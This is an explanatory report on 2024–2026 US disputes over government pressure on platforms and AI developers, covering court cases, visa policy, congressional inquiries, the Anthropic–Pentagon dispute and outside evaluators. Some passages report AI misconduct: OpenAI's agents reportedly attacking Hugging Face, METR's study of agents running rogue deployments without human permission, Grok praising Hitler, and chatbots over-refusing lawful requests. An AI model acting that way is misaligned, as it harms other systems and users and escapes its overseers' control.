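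Officials may still criticize speech and try to persuade companies to drop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line between convincing and coercing as a fine one. Under this test, a CDC email explaining that a vaccine claim is false would almost certainly be lawful. The White House's treatment of Facebook in July 2021 is much harder to judge, because officials combined a specific demand with talk of changing a law the company depended on, and the company made concessions.

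An appeals court still dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable. A plaintiff can therefore win a ruling that officials may not do something and still recover nothing from the official who did it.

### How the Missouri case ended

The Supreme Court's ruling ended the injunction but not the lawsuit. In November 2024 Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to seek more documents to establish standing. Trump took office in January 2025 and signed an order declaring that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights". The two sides then spent more than a year working out what the order meant for the case.

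Two plaintiffs left the case after joining the government they were suing. Jay Bhattacharya withdrew in April 2025 because he had become director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants. Martin Kulldorff, another critic of Covid lockdowns, withdrew in March 2026 after taking a post in the health department. Eleven days later, the remaining plaintiffs signed a settlement, the *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana.

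Under the settlement, the Surgeon General, the CDC and the cybersecurity agency CISA may not, for ten years, threaten to punish Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube for leaving up the plaintiffs' posts. The agencies also may not direct or veto those companies' moderation decisions. Officials may still send platforms information and call a post false. The settlement protects only the plaintiffs and does not cover the White House or the FBI. If an agency breaks the agreement, Judge Doughty can only declare the offending statement void and order the agency to retract it.

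In *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), Senator Eric Schmitt's office announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government had censored Americans. The settlement quotes Trump's order to that effect, but under a later clause, the agreement is not an admission about any allegation in the case. The settlement may matter more as an example, since the Washington Post's editorial board praised it as something future litigants could use against a government that bullies platforms, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* (2026).

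In May, the Justice Department (2026) also settled a suit brought by the journalist Alex Berenson, one of the writers of the Twitter Files. Neither settlement required a judge to decide whether the Biden White House had coerced anyone, and after four years of litigation there is still no final ruling on that question.

### The visa policy and the five Europeans

While the Trump administration was preparing to settle, it was also using its powers against people it accused of censorship. On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who were "complicit" in censoring Americans. An internal memo gave examples, such as threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms or fining the platforms. In July the State Department revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several of his colleagues and members of their families.

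The policy relies on a law that lets the secretary exclude foreigners whose entry could seriously harm US foreign policy. The law generally bars him from excluding people for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. To make an exception, he must personally decide that admitting the person would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest, and must notify four congressional committees.

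In early December, the State Department sent consular officers a cable about H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. The department told officers to search applicants' résumés, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work in "fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety", or in combating misinformation, and to pursue a finding of ineligibility if they found any. WBHM's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* reports the department's defense that letting foreigners lead such censorship would "insult and injure the American people".

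On December 5 the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On December 23 he announced action against five Europeans, whom Poynter (2026) and the later court ruling identify:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, had warned Musk in 2024 that X could face penalties over illegal content.
- Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which pressed platforms and advertisers to act on its research. He lived in the United States as a permanent resident.
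- Clare Melford co-founded the Global Disinformation Index, which published ratings of how likely news sites were to carry disinformation.
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg lead HateAid, a German group that helps targets of online abuse get posts removed.

Rubio barred all five from the country and found Ahmed deportable. Under Secretary Sarah B. Rogers had recommended the finding against Ahmed. She had been one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo* and helped persuade the Supreme Court that officials may not use their power to suppress a disfavored view. She might reply that the five were themselves trying to suppress Americans' views. That reply has some merit, because Facebook acted against the "disinformation dozen" after Ahmed's group named them. But Ahmed had only written about them and campaigned against them, and he had no power to punish Facebook for refusing to act.

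### The order of July 14, 2026

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. The government's lawyers argued that the policy covered only visas and that the finding against Ahmed was a separate, individual decision. They said the policy targeted people who helped foreign governments censor Americans, and that someone who merely advocated moderation had "nothing to fear". They also argued that courts should defer to the executive on immigration and that any injury to the coalition came from its members' own choices.

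Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected these arguments in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). The department's own memo cited the goals of the May policy to justify deporting Ahmed, and Rogers had told Congress that Ahmed was one of the policy's targets. When Boasberg asked how the private researchers and nonprofit leaders among the five had helped a foreign government, the government's lawyer said he lacked the full factual records. Boasberg concluded that the limit the lawyers described did not match what the department had done.

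The coalition also established standing, which the Missouri plaintiffs had failed to do. Members had refused to be named on its research report, and some had asked to be removed from its website. It stopped holding events in the United States and split its annual summit in two so that members would not have to cross the border, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. The government described this as anxiety, but Boasberg answered that Rubio had already acted against the leaders of two member organizations and had warned others to "reverse course".

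Both cases involved third parties reacting to officials, but the evidence was different. Facebook had its own reasons for restricting vaccine posts, whereas the coalition's members testified that they had withdrawn because of the policy and would return without it. The department had also said it was "ready and willing" to expand its list, so the coalition didn't have to guess whether the government would act again. These differences weigh against an objection a conservative critic could raise, that the courts gave only the side favoring moderation the benefit of the doubt.

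On the First Amendment, Boasberg found that the policy probably punished one viewpoint, because a foreigner who called for less moderation had no comparable reason to worry. He rejected the government's argument that it was regulating conduct, namely censorship, and held that officials can't remove protection from research and advocacy by relabeling them. The Trump administration had accepted a very similar principle in the Missouri settlement, agreeing that speech does not lose protection by being called "misinformation."

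Boasberg then compared the policy's unlawful uses with its lawful ones. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress Americans' speech. The Brazilian case fitted that description, and Breton's was "at most a closer case". But the December cable applied to every H-1B applicant with a background in the listed fields, so he concluded that the unlawful uses were probably substantial. The weakest part of this comparison is its evidence about the cable, which the department never released. Boasberg relied on NPR's account, although the government acknowledged that the cable existed.

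Judge Boasberg suspended the visa policy for everyone it covered, not only the coalition's members, but did not rule on any individual's visa or deportation. He also refused to issue a special order against retaliation because he found the remaining risk too speculative. Internet Cases' *Anti-Trump judge blocks visa policy designed to protect Americans from foreign censorship* gives the opposing view in its title. A stronger objection is that the Supreme Court usually defers to presidents on who may enter the country, and a higher court might think Boasberg gave that deference too little weight.

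The government had not appealed by late October, judging by the filings listed in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition. Boasberg had partly granted the coalition's request to clarify the order, and the two sides were still arguing about the rest.

### What this would protect at an AI company

None of these cases involved an AI developer, so applying them to one takes some inference. The company would have the strongest claim. If an official threatened to investigate a developer unless its chatbot gave friendlier answers about the president, *Vullo* would apply directly, and the company could sue without having to prove what some other business would do. The company's rules for those answers may also count as its own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court (2024) treated a platform's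 choices about which posts to display as protected expression. But Barrett wrote separately that such choices might not be protected if a company left them to an AI system, so a developer would be wise to keep evidence that people wrote its rules.

The same limits would apply to an administration that wanted stricter AI models. Officials could show a developer that its model helped with a biological weapon and urge it to fix the problem, but they could not threaten punishment to make the model refuse to make a lawful political argument. The Missouri settlement would not help a user who suspected such a threat, since it covers five social media services and no AI products.

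Employees would have much less protection than the company. A private employer can close a safety team to please an administration without violating the First Amendment. None of the platforms sued the Biden administration in *Murthy*, and an AI company might also prefer to comply, although Anthropic fought the Pentagon in their dispute. If a company complied, dismissed employees would have to show that official pressure caused the decision, and the company could usually point to costs or a change of strategy. Officials could also name an employee and call her work censorship, as Kellyanne Conway did with Roth, as long as they did not threaten punishment. The rulings also do not stop congressional subpoenas, leaks or private lawsuits.

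Foreign employees face a more direct risk. AI companies hire through the H-1B program, and their misuse teams recruit people with trust and safety experience. An applicant who once reviewed posts for Facebook would have fit the cable's description, even if her new job was stopping people from using a chatbot to write malware. An engineer who handled legal compliance might have too. An alignment researcher with no background in moderation probably would not have, unless the department widened its criteria.

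Boasberg's order protects these applicants only while it remains in effect. It doesn't entitle anyone to a visa, and courts seldom review individual refusals, so an applicant might never learn whether her work history was the reason. Employees already in the United States, particularly permanent residents, have a stronger position. The order's reasoning could also apply beyond social media. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* notes that another federal court ruled against the administration's attempts to deport noncitizen students and academics over pro-Palestinian advocacy. A new policy aimed at foreigners who supposedly censor AI models would raise the same problem, but someone would have to challenge it in a new case.

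*Vullo* is the most useful precedent for outside evaluators. If an official told a developer to drop an evaluator because of its published warnings, and hinted that refusing could cause trouble over an export license, the official would be doing roughly what the NRA accused Vullo of doing to Lloyd's. The evaluator could sue even though the threat went to its client. It would still need evidence of the threat, probably from the developer, which would have strong reasons to keep quiet. It would also have to show that the developer had not dropped it over price or poor work. Its claim would be weaker if it had only written confidential reports, because the government could say it was objecting to a business service, not to speech.

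Foreign evaluators would also have to consider whom they work for. A British researcher at a nonprofit that tests models with a developer's consent resembles Melford or Ahmed. Boasberg thought the government probably could not use the policy to punish their work. A European regulator who threatened to fine an American developer over its chatbot's political answers would be much more like Breton, and might get no help from the ruling.

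## Federal pressure on AI companies over "censorship" and "woke AI", 2024 to 2026

Congress's first complaints about AI and censorship were still about social media posts. In February 2024, the House subcommittee investigating Stanford published a report on National Science Foundation grants for software to detect misinformation. Hageman (2026), a Republican who served on the subcommittee, recalls in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* that the subcommittee called the projects "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools". A University of Michigan team had made the accusation easier by promising platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship".

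By December 2024 the complaint was about the models themselves. In the report *Censorship's Next Frontier*, House Republicans argued that the Biden administration had pressed AI developers to "advance equity", stop "algorithmic discrimination" and reduce "harmful and biased outputs". According to the passages Hageman quotes, the companies "raced to comply" and let the government inspect new models before release.

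The argument has some force. Facebook users can at least see when their posts disappear, but someone who asks a chatbot about immigration can't know how it would have answered under different training. Google had also just provided a famous example of training gone wrong when its Gemini model drew racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms in February 2024. Google paused the feature and explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that made no sense.

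The critics also had evidence of a political lean. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats generally saw the answers as leaning left. The survey does not show that officials caused this, since a lean could come from the text a model learned from, the people who rated its answers in training or the company's own rules.

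The committee's argument that officials had caused it depended on reading "bias" broadly. An official who asks a company to reduce harmful bias may want a chatbot to avoid conservative arguments, which would raise a serious First Amendment question. The official may instead want résumé-screening software to stop rejecting qualified women, which is ordinary civil rights policy. The committee needed the messages between officials and developers to tell which the Biden administration had meant.

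### Letters and subpoenas

On March 13, 2025, Jordan wrote to sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, asking for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content in AI systems. The request covered January 1, 2020 to January 20, 2025.

The same sixteen companies had signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments on AI safety between July 2023 and July 2024. Those commitments included research on avoiding harmful bias. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had not signed and did not get a letter. Its absence from the list of signatories is a simpler explanation for this than a favor to one of Trump's allies.

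Jordan's letters were almost certainly requests rather than subpoenas, though press accounts disagree. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* and Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* call them subpoenas. The committee's own announcement, reposted as Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, says only that Jordan "sent letters". The committee's index of its correspondence, House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, labels other demands from those weeks as subpoenas and these as letters "for information".

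The difference matters because Congress can hold a company in contempt for defying a subpoena, while a company may legally decline a request. In practice, few companies would ignore a letter from a chairman who had been issuing subpoenas on related subjects for weeks. The confusion probably arose because so many similar demands went out at about the same time:

| Date | Recipients | Form | Subject |
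|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 2025 | Eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and X | Subpoena | Foreign governments' rules on speech |
| March 6, 2025 | Alphabet | Subpoena | Contacts with the Biden administration over censorship |
| March 13, 2025 | Sixteen AI companies | Request | Contacts with the Biden administration over AI |
| November 5, 2025 | OpenAI | Subpoena | Foreign governments' rules on speech |
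| March 16, 2026 | Ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI | Letter about existing subpoenas | Foreign governments' rules on speech |

Jordan did subpoena OpenAI eight months later, but on a different subject, its communications with foreign governments about content moderation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025), he was worried that rules in the European Union, Britain and Brazil would affect what Americans could say on AI services. His concern is plausible because a developer that trains one model for every country may find it easiest to follow the strictest country's rules everywhere.

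The March 2026 letters added little to that subpoena. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), Jordan wrote after reports that European officials had moved to an encrypted app and set their messages to delete automatically. He told the ten companies that they still had to preserve and hand over such messages. Apple's copy (House Judiciary Committee, 2026) shows that the demand also covered employees' internal discussions of what foreign governments had told them, which gave employees who had seen what happened to Twitter's internal chat good reason to take notice.

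xAI was probably on the list because of X. The ten recipients match the companies that Jordan had already subpoenaed, except that xAI appears where X had been, and xAI had bought X in March 2025. The letter is therefore weak evidence that the committee was investigating Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Drawing on the foreign subpoenas, the House Judiciary Committee reported in February 2026 that the European Commission had used more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 to press platforms to change their worldwide rules (*New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech*, 2026). The main findings it announced were about social media, not chatbots' answers.

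The committee does not appear to have published anything from the sixteen companies' replies about the Biden administration. In July 2026, Hageman was still relying on the December 2024 report when she promoted her Preventing AI Censorship Act, which would let people sue federal employees who use AI to violate their speech rights. If the replies had contained an official's order to change a model's political answers, she would have had good reason to quote it. The companies may have withheld documents, or the committee may be keeping some for later, but so far less public evidence supports the accusation of federal coercion over AI than the one about Facebook and Covid.

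### A new name and a purchasing rule

The Trump administration had more direct tools than letters. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. The center's public mission changed more than its technical work, since it kept testing for cyber and biological risks. On July 23, Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that could distort a model. A government can choose what it buys, and the order warned against regulating models sold to the public. But developers seldom want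 to train a separate model for one customer, so a purchasing rule could still affect the models everyone else gets.

The House committee's 2024 report had recommended keeping the government out of companies' decisions about algorithms and training data. The purchasing order is hard to reconcile with that advice because it gives officials financial influence over those decisions. A supporter would reply that requiring neutrality only removes an influence that the previous administration had added. That argument depends on who judges neutrality. A model could describe the 2020 election as fair because the evidence supports that, and an official who disagreed could call the description ideological.

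In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a consumer-protection case because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer describes this as the logical opposite of Jordan's complaint, since Bailey was objecting that the companies had not restrained their models enough. His office was also representing Missouri in its lawsuit against federal officials for pressuring platforms. Bailey's threat resembled the conduct in *Vullo* much more than a request for research on bias would.

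### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most serious federal action against an AI company was over how the military could use a model, not the model's political answers. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and had loosened its usual terms for national security work. It still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

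In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. Trump then called it a "radical left, woke company", using the language of the censorship dispute in an argument about weapons and surveillance.

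On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Anthropic's model, Claude, in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. The decision also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The Pentagon's best argument is that the military should not have to ask a supplier which lawful operations it may carry out. Unlike a rifle maker, who cannot stop a soldier from firing, an AI developer can train its model to refuse a task, and can change the model after the military has come to depend on it. If Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what their contract allowed, an officer might discover this during an operation.

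Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have resolved the dispute by buying from another company. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and negotiated over them, which a company planning to sabotage its customer would have little reason to do. Declaring Anthropic a security risk went well beyond ending a contract, because it restricted what other businesses could use in their own defense work. Rival developers could see what might happen to them if they refused. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days, accepting lawful-use language while saying that its terms still protected against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

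Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different legal powers. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing.

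Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a risk the law covered. He thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority's reasoning could apply to other developers, since every company that trains a model to refuse certain requests has the technical ability that worried the Pentagon. Anthropic differed from them because it had insisted on keeping limits the department did not want.

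The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude, even though the other designation was unlawful. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The 180 days ran out on September 2, before the appeals court ruled, so even if Anthropic wins later, military staff and contractors may already have switched to other products.

Hegseth made a formal decision and gave written notice rather than jawboning, so Anthropic did not face the causation problem that defeated the users in *Murthy*. But a company can prove that officials punished it illegally and still lose the government as a customer.

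### What the companies changed

AI companies changed their rules for political answers during these years, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to federal pressure, because they also had commercial reasons. A chatbot that lectures conservatives will lose conservative customers regardless of who is president.

OpenAI's changes began before the federal inquiries. In May 2024, it published the first version of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, which already made an objective point of view the default. On February 12, 2025, OpenAI published a longer version that embraced "intellectual freedom" and discouraged models from avoiding controversial subjects. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was not trying to appease Trump and had long believed in giving users more control.

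That was 23 days after Trump's inauguration, and OpenAI had reasons to want good relations with the new administration, so some political motive is plausible. But Jordan's letters cannot have caused the change, because he sent them a month later. The 2024 version also suggests that OpenAI was already moving in this direction under Biden.

Meta was more explicit when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It said that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on such topics, compared with 7% for an earlier model. Meta's explanation for the lean resembles Zuckerberg's criticism of fact-checkers three months earlier, so Llama 4 can reasonably be seen as part of the same change of direction at the company. It is just as uncertain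 how much of it was conviction.

The clearest link between pressure and a specific change at Meta comes from a private lawsuit. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued the company after its chatbot falsely linked him to the Capitol attack. In August 2025, Meta settled and made him an adviser on ideological bias in its AI. No official appears to have required this. As in *Hines v. Stamos*, a private plaintiff could pressure defendants whom the government had not charged with anything, although Starbuck's complaint was much more concrete.

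OpenAI and Anthropic then published tests of political bias, OpenAI in October 2025 and Anthropic in November. Both published before November 20, the 120-day deadline that the purchasing order had set for the White House budget office to issue detailed guidance. A developer that wanted federal contracts could expect to need such evidence.

OpenAI's test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. For each topic, the company wrote questions ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. A separate model checked the answers for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. The GPT-5 models did worst on emotionally charged prompts, and strongly liberal prompts biased their answers more than strongly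 conservative ones did.

The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias. As with Meta's figures on wrongful removals, the percentage depends heavily on the choice of denominator, since most people ask ChatGPT about homework, cooking or code. At the 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI had reported that summer, 0.01% would still be 250,000 answers a day.

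Anthropic tested whether models treat opposing political requests alike. A tester might ask for one essay arguing that Democratic health policy is better and another arguing that Republican health policy is better. If the model answers the first request with three confident paragraphs and the second with a short list of caveats, the pair fails. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs and had a Claude model grade the responses. Its own Claude Opus 4.1 treated both sides evenly in 95% of pairs, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Grok 4 at 96%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

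A company that designs a test and grades it with its own model can easily favor itself, though Anthropic published the test and reported that two competitors scored higher. Llama 4's result is interesting because Meta had been the most outspoken about correcting a left-wing lean. A company can make its model refuse less often without getting it to treat both sides equally.

There is also some direct evidence that political criticism influenced Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, attacked the company in October 2025, and Amodei replied on October 21 with a public statement rejecting the claim that Claude was unusually biased. Anthropic published its test 23 days later. Its announcement did not mention Sacks or the purchasing order. Anthropic could hardly have built the whole test in three weeks, so the criticism probably affected when it published and how it presented the results more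 than whether it did the work.

None of this proves that officials dictated a particular answer. The letters and the purchasing order did not require any company to dismiss staff, and there is little public evidence that a developer cut a safety or policy team because of them. So far, federal pressure seems to have made work on political bias more important inside these companies, which is roughly the opposite of what happened at Meta, where the pressure helped end a program.

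Some of the new work is useful regardless of what prompted it. Users on either political side can learn from a published test with a stated method, whereas Twitter limited accounts secretly. The risk is that a company will adjust its models until the complaints stop. Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot, and in July 2025, without a federal order to do so, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI withdrew the instruction.

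### When models refuse too much

Some critics outside the Republican Party also worry about excessive restriction. In July 2026 the Oversight Board published a study of how chatbots refuse requests. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech*, the Board warned that AI models could carry governments' limits on expression to users in other countries. The Board has often defended moderation, so its warning is hard to dismiss as part of a campaign against trust and safety.

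Suppose an American asks a chatbot for a joke about a foreign king whose country jails people for insulting him. The joke is legal in the United States, but if the chatbot refuses, the foreign law has in effect restricted someone it does not govern. The joke was never written, so an appeal cannot restore it the way it could restore a removed Facebook post.

The Board could not determine why the models answered as they did. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have made them cautious because of legal risks. Jordan's subpoena to OpenAI could help test the second explanation, since a company that restricts answers to satisfy a foreign regulator may well have discussed it in writing. In this respect, the study is a better justification for the House committee's foreign inquiry than anything the committee has published about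 chatbots.

The first explanation would be much harder to investigate that way. The Board asked its questions in English, but a separate group of scholars at American universities questioned chatbots in several languages. They found that foreign governments can influence US-built models by shaping the non-English text the models learn from. A state that controls its newspapers can affect a model's answers without contacting the developer. A committee would then have no email to subpoena and no employee who had decided to censor anyone, and the developer would need its own researchers to find and correct the problem.

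## The 2026 campaign against outside evaluators inside AI companies

Until September 2026, federal officials had aimed most of their complaints about AI at the companies that build it. That month, President Trump's advisers and allies began criticizing a much smaller group, the outside organizations that test AI models for serious dangers, and compared them directly with the trust and safety teams of the previous decade.

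The dispute began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wanted every leading developer to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement immediately, whatever its competitors did. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

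Altman had reason to want outside evaluators because OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he made his promise after details of the attack alarmed people in the field. METR had helped investigate the attack.

Companies had previously brought in outside testers mostly to examine a particular model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asked more broadly whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. To answer that, evaluators need to know what work a company gives its agents, what its monitors record and whether anyone reads the alerts, none of which they can learn by using a public chatbot.

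### From "hoax" to "Trust & Safety 2.0"

Trump responded to the calls for restraint on September 14, in posts described in *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had attacked Anthropic the previous year, was milder that day. He argued that safety was up to the developers and that the public alarm was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

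The Pentagon singled out effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, when it posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The movement grew in the 2010s around causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and parts of it later made AI safety a priority (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. By September 17 there were enough such posts that *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described them as a campaign.

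Sacks (2026) made the comparison with social media the next day in *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*. He argued that platforms had created trust and safety teams during the panics over Russia and Covid to censor conservatives and dissidents, and that the teams had worked with left-wing nonprofits to get around the First Amendment. In his account, Musk ended this by buying Twitter and releasing the Twitter Files. Now, he said, the plan was to put "unfireable EA minders inside every AI company". He predicted that evaluators who didn't get what they wanted would tell the press that the company was risking humanity, and that reporters would celebrate them as whistleblowers.

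Three days later, the Foundation for Freedom Online published a longer version of the argument, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It compared the evaluators to the early "censorship industry" and described AI companies, safety groups, donors and journalists as parts of one self-reinforcing system. Mike Benz, the group's founder, had offered Taibbi the "missing pieces" about Stanford's researchers in 2023, so the argument had passed from one dispute to the other partly through him.

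That week a memo was also circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. The memo also covered abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds" and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, once the movement's best-known donor, but it did not directly connect Amodei to any of those ideas.

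Calling Amodei a founder of effective altruism is a stretch, but critics have grounds for linking him to the movement. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who started a charitable-giving pledge in 2009. Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member, and he may be sincere. But Scribner cites a magazine investigation that found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Torres, a longtime critic of the movement who had no part in the administration's campaign, counts Amodei among "the very first EAs" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026).

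### The argument as its makers would put it

Bass (2026), a commentator on X, claimed to have audited the finances behind Anthropic's safety allies. By his figures, the foundation Good Ventures, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held Anthropic stock worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass argued that the same pool of money supports METR and the Tarbell Center, which helps journalists publish stories about AI risk. In his account, METR could not risk damaging Anthropic because many of the organizations behind METR would fail if the company collapsed, and the frightening articles would create demand for more evaluators. He wanted Congress to investigate.

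Staff also move between AI companies, evaluators and the philanthropies that fund them, and many have known each other for years. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left. People who share friends, employers and politics may all overlook the same mistake, even if nobody conspires.

Critics also asked who could overrule the evaluators. An evaluator with employee-like access would learn a company's secrets without answering to its shareholders or to voters. A chief executive might give in to an unreasonable demand because refusing would produce a headline about endangering the human race. Critics had in mind Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just quit Anthropic with a public warning that reached more than a hundred million people in a day. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued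 that Coxon had held these fears long before he joined the industry, and that an organized network had helped with the publicity. Goertzel, himself an AI researcher, accepted that Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt".

The last step concerns speech. On social media, "safety" work targeted spam and terrorism, but during the pandemic it expanded to cover some true stories about vaccine side effects. "Alignment" could expand in the same way. An evaluator who reviews how a company trains its model can comment on the values the model learns, and users would never see those comments. The Foundation for Freedom Online says the people who define "safe" and "aligned" stand to gain influence over these tools' output. Conservatives who remembered Twitter's denials that it limited accounts had reason to ask who would choose the evaluators and what would keep their role from expanding.

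### The money and the friendships

Bass's claim that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong. METR says it is funded by donations, and a spokesperson told the news site Axios that it takes no funding from frontier labs. It does accept free access and tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks METR could resell its tokens for many millions of dollars, though he is sure it never would. The free tokens are still a benefit that a company could withdraw.

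The evidence for an indirect connection is stronger. Gyges traces it through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which he calls the main funder of nonprofit work on AI. Its primary donors are investors in Anthropic, and it funded the research center from which METR later split off. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding included $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it.

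The Foundation for Freedom Online also brought up RAND, but as evidence that METR had government ties, noting that RAND gets more than half of its money from the federal government. If Gyges is right, the RAND money that reached METR came from private philanthropy. METR does advise the European Union's AI office and work with Britain's AI Security Institute. It discloses both connections, and neither gives the Trump administration's opponents in Washington any control over it.

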